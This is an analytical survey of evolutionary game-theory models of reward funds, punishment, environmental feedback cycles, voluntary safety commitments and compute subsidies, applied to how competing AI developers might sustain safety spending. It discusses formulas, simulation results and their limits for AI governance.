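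Rewards make it much easier to escape from universal defection. In a simulated population of 100 where donors never had this information, a better strategy took over after about 500 random changes of strategy when rewards were available, compared with almost 500,000 without them. This advantage disappeared as information improved.

But rewarding didn't last. The population usually ended up with players who punished defectors and cooperated unless they knew they could get away with defecting. Hilbe and Sigmund explain that rewarding takes little from a player's payoff when cooperators are rare but a lot when nearly everyone cooperates, while punishing the occasional defector takes little. Players who cooperate and punish but don't reward still collect rewards from others, so they earn more than the rewarders.

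*Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* extends this idea to groups that can pay into a reward fund or a punishment fund, and finds that rewards are again a step towards punishment. *First carrot, then stick* recommends that an institution controlling both use rewards first, then punishment. Labs are less able to punish each other than the players in these models. If they let a reward fund lapse with no penalty ready to replace it, they may end up in Sasaki and Uchida's cycle rather than Hilbe and Sigmund's stable outcome.

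The model seems to conflict with Rand and colleagues' experiment, in which rewards increased relative to punishment. Hilbe and Sigmund trace the difference to a restriction in their model, where players can't withhold rewards from someone for failing to reward others, whereas players in the experiment could. Being able to withhold rewards in this way would also help a fund among labs, provided that members could see who had stopped paying and respond.

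### Larger rewards and adjustable rewards

Szolnoki and Perc (2010), in *Reward and cooperation in the spatial public goods game*, found that a bigger reward can allow defectors to return. They placed players on a square grid, where each interacted with four neighbours and tended to copy those who earned more. Rewarders gave up some of their own earnings to reward every contributor in their group.

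In one set of simulations, the multiplier on the common pool was 2 and giving a reward reduced the giver's payoff only slightly. Once the reward was large enough, rewarders drove out the defectors. But when it rose above about 0.78, cooperators who gave no rewards could also survive by living near rewarders, and defectors returned to exploit them. Defectors disappeared again only when the reward passed about 0.87. They did better with a multiplier of 3.5, making up as much as 19 percent of the population.

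Szolnoki and Perc compare this with predators and prey. Feeding the prey can end up helping the predators, and generous rewards similarly helped defectors by supporting the cooperators they exploited. With a multiplier of 4.4, however, cooperation could survive without rewards, and larger rewards reduced the number of defectors. Larger rewards can backfire only when the public good is too weak to sustain cooperation by itself, and then only over part of the range of rewards.

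The three strategies kept replacing one another across the grid, but their overall shares could stay steady because defectors were taking over one patch while rewarders were recovering another. An observer who followed only total cooperation could therefore miss the cycle among individual players.

Another approach is to change the reward as cooperation changes. Hua and Liu (2023), in *Coevolutionary dynamics of population and institutional rewards in public goods games*, model an institution that raises the reward when cooperation falls and lowers it when cooperation rises. Everyone pays for the scheme, so there is no second-order free riding. If *x* is the share of cooperators, *a* the strength of the reward, and *α* and *β* its minimum and maximum, then

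rate of change of *a* = (*a* − *α*)(*β* − *a*)[*u*(1 − *x*) − *x*].

The number *u* measures how strongly the institution reacts to defectors compared with cooperators. A reward between its limits stops changing when the last bracket is zero, at *x* = *u*/(*u* + 1), which is two-thirds cooperation if *u* is 2. In an example with groups of five, cooperation and rewards swing a little at first, then settle at two-thirds cooperation and a reward strength of about 1.34.

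Under this arrangement, a lower reward invites defection and a higher one brings cooperators back, but the resulting swings die out because contributors share a fixed budget. When there are fewer contributors, each gets more, so contributing becomes more attractive even before the institution changes anything. The institution in the model also sees the current level of cooperation. A funder that learned about labs' safety spending a year late might keep reacting to a problem that had already passed, and Hua and Liu's result doesn't cover that case.

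Their model can also reach full cooperation with the reward at its minimum, but this minimum isn't necessarily small. In their example, a player who contributes 1 to the common pool gets 0.6 of it back, a net loss of 0.4. The minimum reward is worth 0.5 to each player when all contribute, which covers the whole loss. This reward also has to continue forever, whereas Sasaki and Uchida's players can abandon their fund.

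### Good conditions that invite defection

Cooperation can also rise and fall without a reward fund. *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* explains that in a fishery, the gain from heavy fishing depends on how many fish there are, and that number depends on how heavily people have been fishing. Vaccination has a similar feedback. When few people vaccinate, an outbreak becomes more likely, and an outbreak gives people a stronger reason to vaccinate.

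Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, turned this into a pair of equations. Let *x* be the share of cooperators and *n* the state of the environment, from 0 (depleted) to 1 (fully restored). With the payoffs in their main example,

*ε* × rate of change of *x* = *x*(1 − *x*)(1 + *x*)(1 − 2*n*),

rate of change of *n* = *n*(1 − *n*)[*θx* − (1 − *x*)].

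The number *ε* sets how quickly behaviour changes compared with the environment, and a small value means behaviour changes faster. The number *θ* is the rate at which cooperators restore the environment divided by the rate at which defectors damage it.

While both strategies are present, every factor in the first equation except the last is positive, so cooperation grows when *n* is below one-half and shrinks when *n* is above it. This reflects an assumption that each player does better by cooperating when the environment is depleted and by defecting when it is restored.

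In the second equation, the environment improves when *θx* is greater than 1 − *x*. The tipping share is therefore

*x* = 1/(1 + *θ*).

If cooperators restore the environment twice as fast as defectors damage it, *θ* is 2 and the environment improves whenever more than a third of players cooperate. If cooperators restore it half as fast as defectors damage it, more than two-thirds must cooperate for it to improve.

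Suppose nearly everyone defects in a depleted environment. Cooperation then has the higher payoff, so it spreads. The environment recovers, which gives defection the higher payoff again. Defectors take over while the environment is still in good condition and gradually deplete it. With the payoffs in the example, this cycle repeats indefinitely without growing or shrinking.

With other payoffs, the swings can grow or die out. Weitz and colleagues show that this depends on two ratios. The first is the gain from defecting against a defector divided by the gain from defecting against a cooperator, both in good conditions. The second is the gain from cooperating with a defector divided by the gain from cooperating with a cooperator, both in bad conditions. If the first ratio is larger, the swings grow. If it is smaller, they die out and the population settles at a mixture of cooperators and defectors.

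In one example, the first ratio is 0.25/0.5, or 0.5, and the second is 0.25/1.5, or about 0.17, so the swings grow. Raising the payoff from cooperating alone in bad conditions from 1 to more than 1.5 would make them die out. This suggests that paying a lab that keeps up its safety work after others have stopped may do more to prevent a collapse than paying every lab when things are going well.

When the swings grow, the population gets closer to the extremes each time and stays longer near each one. The cycle therefore never settles into a regular rhythm, and a long calm period could just mean that it is slowing down. The outcome also depends on how fast behaviour changes relative to the environment. In *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024), where resources differ from place to place, the oscillation gives way to an equilibrium when the resources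 update fast enough. *Limit Cycles Analysis and Control of Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2022) notes that a difference in speed can also produce limit cycles.

For frontier labs, the environment could be the number of serious incidents or the public's confidence in AI products. A bad incident might make careful labs more attractive to customers, and a few quiet years might make their caution look like a waste of money. But the model also requires cooperation to become each lab's best choice once conditions are bad. Damage that hurts every lab equally doesn't do this, because a careful lab would still pay for repairs while its rivals shared the benefit.

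### How to tell the two cycles apart

Safety spending that rose and fell would fit both explanations. Records of who paid for rewards and how conditions changed would help distinguish them.

| Observation | Reward-fund cycle | Environmental cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Before cooperation falls | Members stop paying into the fund but keep contributing to the public good | Conditions improve, perhaps with fewer incidents |
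| Before cooperation recovers | A few participants start paying for rewards again | Conditions get worse |
| An outsider keeps the fund full | The cycle should stop if each contributor's reward covers the cost of contributing | The cycle can continue if the reward is too small to offset the temptation in good conditions |
| Conditions stay the same | The cycle can continue | The cycle should stop |

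The most distinctive sign of a reward-fund cycle is a period when labs still do safety work but no longer pay for one another's rewards. An environmental cycle can occur without such a period, and its distinctive sign is a recovery after damage when nobody has offered a new reward.

Timing alone could mislead, because labs that cut their safety work might also report fewer incidents, making conditions appear to improve as they got worse. An independent count of incidents would be more useful than the labs' own reports. A recession or a sudden technical advance could also change both fund payments and safety spending without either causing the other, which is one reason to look for the same order of events in more than one cycle.

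The two mechanisms can operate together. *Investigating the impact of environmental feedback on the optional prisoner's dilemma* (Shuvo and Kabir, 2024) combines environmental feedback with a three-strategy cycle in which players can also refuse to take part. Depending on the strength of the feedback, the model produces stable mixtures of strategies, oscillations, or chaos, in which small initial differences lead to very different paths. If labs behaved this way, even good records might not be enough to identify which mechanism caused a particular fall in cooperation.

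### From large populations to a few labs

The comparisons in the reward-fund table don't require a large population. A member of a five-lab fund with the same payoffs would also gain 0.05 by letting the others pay. But the smooth, repeating cycle that this temptation produces in a population of millions may not occur with so few labs.

With four labs, each decision changes the share of cooperators by 25 percentage points. If the tipping share is one-third, the environment gets worse with one cooperating lab and improves with two. One company's decision could therefore reverse the trend, for reasons that might have little to do with the average payoffs in the model, such as the arrival of a new chief executive.

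Chance also matters more in small groups. Lin and Weitz (2019), in *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons*, simulated the environmental model with 10,000 individuals instead of an infinite population. The equations predicted an endless approach to the extremes, but the simulation eventually reached one. Everyone then used the same strategy, so there was no other strategy left to copy. In Szolnoki and Perc's model, one strategy could also die out by chance on small grids and end the cycle, so they used grids with between 160,000 and 25 million players.

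A lab isn't stuck in this way, because it can return to a policy that no other lab currently follows. This also makes imitation a poor description of how a lab decides. It may well copy a successful rival, but it may also anticipate how its rivals will react.

In Hauert and colleagues' model, players can cooperate, defect or stay out of the game for a fixed income. These three strategies replace each other in a cycle like the one with rewarders, but whether the cycle lasts depends on how players choose their strategies. It continues if they copy others who earn more, but if they switch to whatever is best given what everyone is doing now, the swings shrink and the population settles at a stable mixture. *General non-linear imitation leads to limit cycles in eco-evolutionary dynamics* (2022) finds that how players imitate also affects whether environmental feedback produces repeating cycles.

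Hauert and colleagues didn't test a reward fund, so the fund's cycle might not disappear in the same way. Even if it did, safety work could settle at a low level, which could be just as disappointing as a level that rises and falls. In the version with imitation, players who could leave the game earned no more in the long run than if the public good had never existed.

The players in Sasaki and Uchida's model also never meet the same group again, which makes the fund more fragile than it would be among labs. Suppose five labs all pay into a fund, all five must contribute to the public good, and a shortfall costs more than 0.1. A lab that stops paying into the fund earns 1.10 instead of 1.05 in that round. If the other four respond by permanently stopping their own payments, it earns 0.90 in every later round. The lab then gains by leaving only if it thinks the chance of each further round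 is below 25 percent. Players who copied the highest earner would not make this calculation.

Experiments support the general idea. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) reports that people cooperate more in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when another round is more likely. The fund could also exclude members that don't pay. With the same numbers, rewarders would earn 1.05 when everyone paid, while a cooperator with no access to the fund would earn 0.90, so rewarders would have no reason to stop paying. Sasaki and Unemi likewise found that a simple sanction on second-order free riders could lead to a stable population of only rewarders.

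Both remedies require labs to know who has paid, which is much easier than knowing how much useful safety work each has done. The threat of ending payments does not deter a lab that expects to win the race soon and puts the chance of another round below 25 percent.

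## A model of competing AI developers that reward each other's safety

Players in the reward-fund models pay each other in money. Competing AI developers could also reward a rival by speeding up its work, for example by lending it staff or sharing knowledge that helps it finish its next product sooner. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models what happens if safe developers reward each other in this way.

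### The race

Their model builds on an earlier one from *To regulate or not* (2019), which took a theoretical approach because there was too little data on AI races. Two developers race through a fixed number of steps. A developer that takes precautions moves at speed 1 and pays a cost *c* each round. One that skips them avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed *s*. The developers split a small market income each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize *B*, which they share if they tie. A developer that wins or ties after skipping all precautions loses everything with probability *p_r*.

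In the paper's examples, the prize is 10,000 and a safe developer takes 100 rounds to finish the race, so the prize is worth 100 per round. The market income is 4 and the cost of safety is 1, so both are small enough to ignore. The model uses average earnings per round, so the same prize is worth more to a developer that finishes sooner. If *W* is the number of rounds the race takes at speed 1, the earnings are roughly as follows.

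| | Against a safe developer | Against an unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer earns | *B*/2*W* | 0 |
| Unsafe developer earns | (1 − *p_r*) × *sB*/*W* | (1 − *p_r*) × *sB*/2*W* |

Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones if *B*/2*W* is greater than (1 − *p_r*) × *sB*/2*W*, or

*p_r* > 1 − 1/*s*.

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, safety is better for the pair once the risk passes 0.33.

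Whether safety spreads is a separate matter. Han and colleagues imagine 100 developers who meet in pairs and sometimes copy one another. A developer is more likely to copy a rival that earns more, but it can also copy one that earns less, and now and then it tries something at random. In a large population, safe developers are more likely to take over from unsafe ones than the reverse if safety earns more against an even mixture of the two. This requires *B*/2*W* to exceed (1 − *p_r*) × 3*sB*/2*W*, or

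*p_r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

With *s* at 1.5, this threshold is 0.78, which leaves three regions.

| Risk of disaster | Better for developers as a group | What tends to spread |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe development | Unsafe development |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe development | Unsafe development |
| Above 0.78 | Safe development | Safe development |

The middle region contains two games. At a risk of 0.6, an unsafe developer earns 60 against a safe one, while two safe developers earn 50 each. Skipping precautions is the better choice whatever the rival does, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. At a risk of 0.75, the unsafe developer earns only 37.5 against a safe one, so it would do better to be safe too. This is a coordination game, in which developers stay safe if more than about 60 percent of them already are. The first game gives way to the second at a risk of 1 − 1/(2*s*), or 0.67, and how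 well rewards work depends a lot on which game applies.

"Better" here means better for the developers. In the model, a developer that causes a disaster loses everything, but its rival and the public are unharmed, which is a strange assumption for advanced AI. If each disaster also harmed outsiders by as much as the lost prize was worth, unsafe development would be worthwhile only when the risk was below about 0.17, half the original threshold.

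### Paying a rival in speed

A rewarder in this model is always safe. When its rival has also been safe, the rewarder raises the rival's speed by *s_β* in the next round and lowers its own by *s_α*. Two rewarders therefore each move at speed 1 + *s_β* − *s_α*. A rewarder gives an unsafe rival no reward and loses the race to it, like any other safe developer.

The same comparison as before shows when rewarders are more likely to replace unsafe developers than the reverse:

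*p_r* > 1 − (1 + *s_β* − *s_α*)/(3*s*).

Rewards lower the threshold only if they speed up the recipient more than they slow down the giver. In an example from Han and colleagues, a reward slows the giver by 1.5 and speeds up the recipient by 3, and the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.44. The net gain would have to be 2 to cover the whole middle region, which means that two developers rewarding each other would move at three times the normal safe speed.

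These rewards are very large. In the example, two rewarders move at speed 2.5, compared with 1.5 for unsafe developers. Real labs might gain this much from an exchange if each had solved a problem that was delaying the other, but sharing an evaluation or an incident report is unlikely to more than double a lab's speed.

The rewards also work by making safe developers faster. That suits companies that want to compete without cutting corners, but it is the opposite of pacing. Labs that rewarded each other this way would reach dangerous capabilities sooner, and the model assumes that their precautions would still be good enough by then.

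### Why rewarders disappear

The next table gives earnings per round in the same example, at a risk of 0.75.

| | Against a safe developer that gives no rewards | Against an unsafe developer | Against a rewarder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, gives no rewards | 50 | 0 | 400 |
| Unsafe | 37.5 | 18.8 | 37.5 |
| Rewarder | 0 | 0 | 125 |

When a rewarder meets a safe developer that doesn't reward it back, the rewarder's speed falls to −0.5, so it loses ground, while its rival moves at speed 4 and takes the prize. Safe developers that don't reward are second-order free riders, and they quickly replace the rewarders. Unsafe developers can then replace the free riders, and rewarders can in turn replace the unsafe developers. This cycle closely resembles the one in a voluntary reward fund.

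The cycle is harder to restart here, though. A lone rewarder makes a profit in Sasaki and Uchida's fund, but among unsafe developers in the race it earns nothing because it has nobody to exchange rewards with. Rewarders start to earn more than unsafe developers only when they make up about 18 percent of the population, and they have to reach that share by chance. That is still much easier than reaching the 60 percent that safe developers need without rewards.

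Han and colleagues find that rewarders remain rare but help safe behaviour to spread. Solving their equations for this example shows that, without incentives, the population spends about 96 percent of the time in the unsafe state. With rewards, it spends about 20 percent of the time there and nearly all the rest in a state where developers act safely but don't reward each other. Rewarders are in the majority well under 1 percent of the time, but they move the population out of the unsafe state, after which safe developers who don't give rewards take over.

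But the same rewards achieve almost nothing at a risk of 0.6, even though this is above the new threshold of 0.44. The population is unsafe more than 99 percent of the time with or without the rewards. Rewarders can still replace unsafe developers, but the safe developers who follow don't last, since at this risk any of them can earn more by skipping precautions. The threshold is only the risk above which rewarders beat unsafe developers, so it overstates how far rewards extend safe behaviour.

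As with Sasaki and Uchida's fund, cooperation continues after the rewards end only if it is worthwhile without them. In the race, that requires a risk above about 0.67.

The rewarders in this model are also unusually generous, because they help any developer that is safe. If they instead helped only developers that had helped them, two rewarders would still earn 125 each, ignoring the cost of the first favour. Against a rewarder, a safe developer that gave nothing would earn 50 and an unsafe one would earn 37.5. No developer would gain by leaving a population of rewarders, so the cycle would stop. At a risk of 0.6, an unsafe developer would earn 60, which is still less than 125. Labs that exchange help could adopt this rule fairly easily, since each knows whether the other has helped it. But if they stopped checking whether the other had been safe, they could keep rewarding each other while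 being unsafe, just as the players in Stoop and colleagues' lake game kept rewarding each other while overfishing.

### Punishment works more often, sometimes too well

A punisher in the model also always takes safety precautions, but it slows down a rival that has skipped them, again losing some of its own speed. Han and colleagues suggest that a company could do this by reporting misconduct to the authorities or the media, or by refusing to collaborate.

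Punishment can help even if the punisher loses as much speed as the rival. If both lose 1.5, the whole speed of an unsafe developer, neither can finish, and the unsafe developer loses a prize it might have kept. Two punishers who meet still complete the race normally. When the prize is large, this favours punishers over unsafe developers throughout the middle region. A reward that slowed the giver as much as it sped up the recipient would not have this effect.

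In most of the cases that Han and colleagues examine in the middle region, punishment reduces unsafe development at least as much as rewards do. Rewards reduce it more when both incentives are costly but have an even larger effect on the other developer. The example with a cost of 1.5 and an effect of 3 is one of these cases. At a risk of 0.75, the model's equations predict that the population spends about 31 percent of the time in the unsafe state with punishment and 20 percent with rewards.

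When the risk is low, strong punishment can suppress development that counts as harmless in the model. If punishing slows the punisher by 0.3 and the rival by 1, the punisher moves at 0.7 and the unsafe developer at 0.5, so the punisher wins the race. This happens even at a risk of 0.1, where two unsafe developers would earn 67.5 each and two safe ones only 50. Rewards don't cause this problem, but only because their effect doesn't last. If rewarders do become established at low risk, other safe developers replace them, and unsafe developers then return.

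Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how risky a technology is, while penalties may be better when the risk is known to be high. That makes sense if the main worry is suppressing useful innovation. It is much less obvious that uncertainty favours rewards, the weaker incentive, when a disaster could also hurt the public.

They also tested a population that could use both incentives. As in Hilbe and Sigmund's model, punishers replace rewarders, and the outcome is about the same as with punishment alone.

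### Letting developers choose whether to commit

A regulator that knew the risk could reserve penalties for cases where safety was worth enforcing. But good data on risk usually arrive late, and a 2022 overview, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, argues that simple penalties or rewards therefore can't fully solve the problem. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes letting developers decide whether to expose themselves to penalties.

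Before each race, two developers can commit to being safe, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. Anyone who breaks it loses speed, but those who refuse to sign can skip precautions without penalty. The model has five strategies:

- sign and be safe, but leave any punishment to others;
- sign, be safe and punish a partner that cheats;
- sign and cheat;
- refuse to sign and be unsafe;
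- refuse to sign but be safe anyway.

Developers using the first two strategies skip precautions if their rival refuses to sign, which protects them from exploitation and gives the rival a reason to sign. At a risk of 0.6, two developers that sign and comply earn 50 each, but if one refuses to sign, both skip precautions and earn 30 each. A developer therefore gains 20 by signing if its rival is also willing, and loses little beyond a small fee for making the commitment if its rival is not. At a risk of 0.1, two unsafe developers earn 67.5 each, so they have no reason to sign. If cheating can be ruled out, developers therefore want to sign exactly when safety is better for both, and no regulator has to estimate the risk.

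This makes the commitment an unusual positive incentive, because the signatory receives no payment but gets a rival that has also promised restraint. Penalties are still necessary because, at a risk of 0.6, a cheater could earn 60 from an honest partner, more than the 50 it would earn by keeping its word.

In the simulations, most developers skip precautions and refuse to sign a commitment when the risk is low. In the lower part of the middle region, most sign, stay safe and punish cheats. At higher risks, most are safe without signing. Unlike punishing every unsafe developer, the option to commit doesn't suppress low-risk development. It also leads to less unsafe behaviour in the middle region than punishing every unsafe developer does when punishment is inefficient.

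Han and colleagues find that some cheaters survive if punishment slows the punisher as much as the cheater. If each loses 1 unit of speed, the honest developer stops while the cheater continues at speed 0.5 and still wins, although it takes about three times as long. An outside institution can impose the penalty instead, so that honest developers don't have to slow down. The results are similar, but weaker in the middle region if the penalty is small.

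The model covers agreements between two developers, and larger groups remain a topic for future research. If four labs made a commitment that took effect only once all of them signed, one refusal would put everyone back in the race, as in the all-or-nothing pool. Letting the agreement start with three members would bring back free riding. The model also assumes that a signatory finds out after one round whether its partner has cheated, but a real lab might hide cheating for much longer.

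### Do companies copy each other or think ahead?

In a preliminary draft of *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) object that this type of model leaves out strategic choice. Such models assume that a kind of natural selection can weed out unsafe developers, whereas real competitors respond to each other's actions. They add that new technologies always carry some risk and that failures hurt other competitors too.

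The objection is serious for the cycle because a calculating developer would see from the table that giving rewards never earns more than being safe without giving them. In a single race with no way to return favours, it would never become a rewarder, and the cycle could not leave the unsafe state. The long-run percentages also come from 100 developers racing repeatedly, with failed strategies able to reappear, whereas a handful of frontier labs may run the most important race only once.

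Rewards can also work better when rivals think ahead. Stafford and Trager model a race between two states in which the leader shares some discoveries and the trailing state stays out of the most dangerous research in return. Regular cash payments may fail to sustain this deal, because the leader has no reason to keep paying once it is far enough ahead, and the other state knows this from the start. Shared knowledge keeps the trailing state able to resume the race, so the leader still has a reason to honour the deal. When the prize for winning is high, such a deal works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large.

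This is a better reason to help a competitor than any in Han and colleagues' model, because the leader gets restraint in return. The form of the reward also matters, because useful knowledge keeps the lab that receives it a credible rival, whereas a lab that receives cash may fall too far behind to enforce a promise.

Han (2023) argues in *Evolutionary game theory* that population models are useful because the value of a strategy depends on how many others use it. Such a model can track which strategies displace others without assuming that anyone works out the best plan in advance. Companies do copy successful competitors, so the assumption that strategies spread by imitation has some basis. Several conclusions also hold without imitation, including the range of risks at which safety is good for both developers together but bad for each one separately. In the journal version of the race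 paper, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that developers may differ in speed, choose intermediate levels of precaution and adjust their pace to a rival's progress, none of which the model includes.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 people played a similar race. Among participants who had just been safe and were level with their opponent, the odds of an unsafe next move were roughly 80 to 90 percent higher if the opponent had just made an unsafe one. Participants who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was less certain. Both patterns came from exploratory analysis after the study's two planned hypotheses had failed, and they don't establish cause and effect.

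The experiment had no rewards, so it didn't test whether help from a rival would have kept participants safe. It suggests that a developer may respond to a rival's caution by being cautious too, which Han and colleagues' unconditional strategies leave out. Han and colleagues had tried adding a developer that starts safe and then copies its rival's last move, but this did not make safety more common, because an unsafe rival already has a lead by the time the developer responds.

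### When users supply the reward

A 2026 review, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, criticises existing race models for leaving out the social setting, including users and institutional incentives. Some newer models add these but don't necessarily reward developers. In *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), for example, the reward goes to regulators who catch unsafe developers. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) also gives incentives to regulators, and lets users consider a regulator's reputation.

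Users can reward developers by adopting their products. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models a developer that earns 4 from each round of use and pays 0.5 to make its product safe. Some users check the product and stop using it if they find it unsafe. Others check for a while, come to trust the developer and then check only occasionally. An unsafe developer also faces a penalty of 0.1, which is too small by itself to make safety worthwhile.

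The outcome depends on the cost of checking. When it is low, developers become safe and stay safe. At a cost of 0.5, safety repeatedly rises and falls because users stop checking when most products are safe, developers then become unsafe, and users start checking again. At a cost of 1, users stop checking, developers become unsafe, and users eventually stop using the products. Safe, widely used products are stable if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety.

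Bashir and colleagues also replaced imitation with reinforcement learning, in which each user and developer learns by trial and error from its own results. The simulations stabilized, and developers stayed safe at higher checking costs than before. With frequent experimentation, 56 percent of developers were still safe when checking cost 2. When users and developers experimented less and learned faster, safety had already collapsed at a cost of 1. The rise and fall of safety in the imitation model may therefore depend on the assumed learning method, but the benefit of low checking costs appears with both methods.

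## Subsidised compute, research grants and legal benefits

A lab that rewards a rival for safety work strengthens a competitor, but a government doesn't have this problem. It can also raise the money through taxes, so the funding can continue if the labs stop contributing. The harder problem is knowing whether the support leads to more safety work. Compute meant for safety research can also train a more capable model, and a grant may pay for work that the lab had already planned.

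### When cheaper compute makes labs less safe

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model labs that buy compute and split it between safety and performance. A lab's chance of winning a prize depends on how well its model performs relative to its rivals' models. If one of two labs has a model that performs twice as well as the other's, it wins two times out of three. Safety determines the chance of a disaster, in which no lab gets the prize and every lab suffers a further loss.

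If *X_s* is the compute a lab spends on safety and *X_p* the compute it spends on performance, then

performance = *B* × *X_p*^*β*,

safety = *A* × *X_s*^*α* × performance^(−*θ*).

*A* and *B* measure how productive the lab is at each kind of work, and *α* and *β* measure how quickly results improve with more compute. *θ* measures how much harder it becomes to keep a model safe as its performance rises. Safety is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a lab with a safety of 9 has a 90% chance of avoiding one.

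If compute becomes cheaper and a lab doubles the amount it devotes to each use, its safety is multiplied by 2^(*α* − *θβ*). When *α* and *β* are both 0.5, so that four times the compute gives twice the result, safety rises if *θ* is below 1 and falls if *θ* is above 1.

| *θ* | Safety is multiplied by | A 10 percent risk of disaster becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 11.7 percent |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 8.5 percent |

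The threshold is *θ* = *α*/*β*, which is 1 in this example. Each lab in the model chooses how much compute to buy and how to divide it, so it doesn't have to double both uses, but Jensen and colleagues find that the same threshold applies when the labs are identical. Cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely when *θ* is above the threshold and makes everyone safer when it is below.

The example also shows why a subsidy could fail if it only requires labs to keep spending the same share of their compute on safety. A lab that doubles its performance compute needs about 2.8 times as much safety compute to stay equally safe when *θ* is 1.5, but only 1.4 times as much when *θ* is 0.5.

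Nobody has conclusively measured *θ* for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues note that it can be low, or even negative, where customers won't buy an unsafe product, as with self-driving cars. They also cite a 2022 study in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew. That is mildly encouraging for everyday behaviour, but it provides little evidence about dangerous capabilities, where a stronger model may well need much more work to control.

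### One lab or all of them

A funder could instead subsidise compute only for the lab it trusts most. This would also change what the other labs do, so it may not be safer than subsidising everyone.

If two labs differ only in how harmful they think a disaster would be, and a funder subsidises the more worried one, that lab can do more safety work but also becomes a stronger competitor. Its less worried rival, now more likely to lose the race, moves compute from safety to performance. The more worried lab's extra safety work may not make up for this. Jensen and colleagues find that under many assumptions it would be better to subsidise the less worried lab, because a comfortable lead puts it under less pressure, while the more worried lab won't cut safety as much to catch up.

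The answer changes if the careful lab is the one that thinks making a model safe takes a lot of work, while the other thinks it is easy. If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster and the labs disagree by enough, it is always better to subsidise the careful lab. If they disagree by less, it may be better to subsidise the other one. If either lab can cause a disaster, whether it wins or not, even a large disagreement doesn't guarantee that the careful lab is the better choice.

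The best policy also depends on differences in skill. Jensen and colleagues model one lab as twice as productive as its rival at performance research, and let the subsidised lab buy compute at half price. If safety gets moderately harder as performance rises, it is best to subsidise the more productive lab, but if it gets much harder, it is best to subsidise neither. If safety barely gets harder, widening the gap between the labs can backfire by pushing the weaker one to cut corners on safety when it otherwise wouldn't.

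All this applies to modest subsidies. As the price one lab pays for compute approaches zero, the chance of a disaster in the model also approaches zero. The rival can barely compete, so the subsidised lab no longer needs to put everything into performance and can use its nearly free compute for safety. But safety may get worse before it gets better, so a government that ran out of money halfway could leave the risk higher than it was before the subsidy.

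This solution leaves one company as the winner. The model includes disasters and the labs' own payoffs, but it leaves out what a single company might do with the most capable AI systems and no serious competitor. Its optimistic result also depends on a fixed prize. If a lab values better performance for its own sake, as most of them surely do, it may keep pushing ahead after its rivals have dropped out, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their result is then no longer strictly true. The funder would also have some trouble correcting a mistake, because a company with no rivals left has less reason to fear losing its subsidy.

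Jensen and colleagues found these results by computer search. They solved the model for many combinations of values and kept the claims that held in all of them, which isn't a proof. Labs in the model choose once, at the same time, and can't enter or leave the race. I trust the warning about moderate subsidies more than any ranking of who should get them.

### Extra safety work, or the same work with someone else's money

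A funder could easily stipulate that its compute be used only for safety research, but this restriction is hard to make effective because the lab also has its own compute. Suppose a lab planned to use 20 units of compute for safety and 80 for performance, and then receives 20 more for safety only. With *α* and *β* at 0.5 and *θ* at 1.5, Jensen and colleagues' equations give the following results:

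| What the lab does with its own 20 safety units | Safety compute | Performance compute | Safety is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps them in safety | 40 | 80 | 1.41 |
| Moves half to performance | 30 | 90 | 1.12 |
| Moves all to performance | 20 | 100 | 0.85 |

In every row, the lab can truthfully report that it spent the whole grant on safety. In the last row, the grant has paid for a more capable model, and the lab is less safe than it would have been without the grant. The grant has no net effect on safety when the lab moves about 14 of its 20 units.

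One remedy is to pay only for safety compute above what the lab was already using. This requires an honest baseline, and a lab that expects a subsidy next year has a reason to keep this year's figure low. A tax credit for safety spending would have the same weakness, and would also give labs a reason to relabel ordinary product work as safety. Several proposals listed in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* come close to such a credit.

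A funder could avoid the accounting by paying for results, offering a discount to labs whose models reach a certain level of safety. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts of this kind. But someone then has to measure safety, and a lab that knows which test decides its discount will train for that test. A good score may become a weaker guide each year to how the model behaves elsewhere. Safety is what the funder wants, but it is much harder to observe than compute hours, which labs can easily divert to other work. A sensible scheme would probably pay partly for compute and partly for measured safety.

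### Where the market already pays

Tsoy's analysis of one AI provider and the firms that build on its AI model helps show where public money would be useful. A firm that makes its own version safer pays for fewer accidents, so it can sell more and take business from its rivals. The industry as a whole does not gain when business moves from one firm to another. With four firms selling moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), Tsoy's formulas imply that each firm values a cut in its accident costs at twice what the cut is worth to the industry. These firms hardly need another reason to invest in safety, at least from the industry's point of view.

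The provider has the opposite problem because it must bargain with each firm for a share of the benefit. Suppose it gets half, charges a flat subscription, and collects data whose usefulness to the firms grows with the square root of the amount. Then, while the firms still do some of their own training, the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry.

Firms top up whatever useful training the provider has done until they reach the level that suits them, so a government subsidy to the provider may not increase the total. The totals below assume that this level is 100 units.

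| Provider's training | Each firm adds | Total behind each product |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 100 |
| 60 | 40 | 100 |
| 120 | 0 | 120 |

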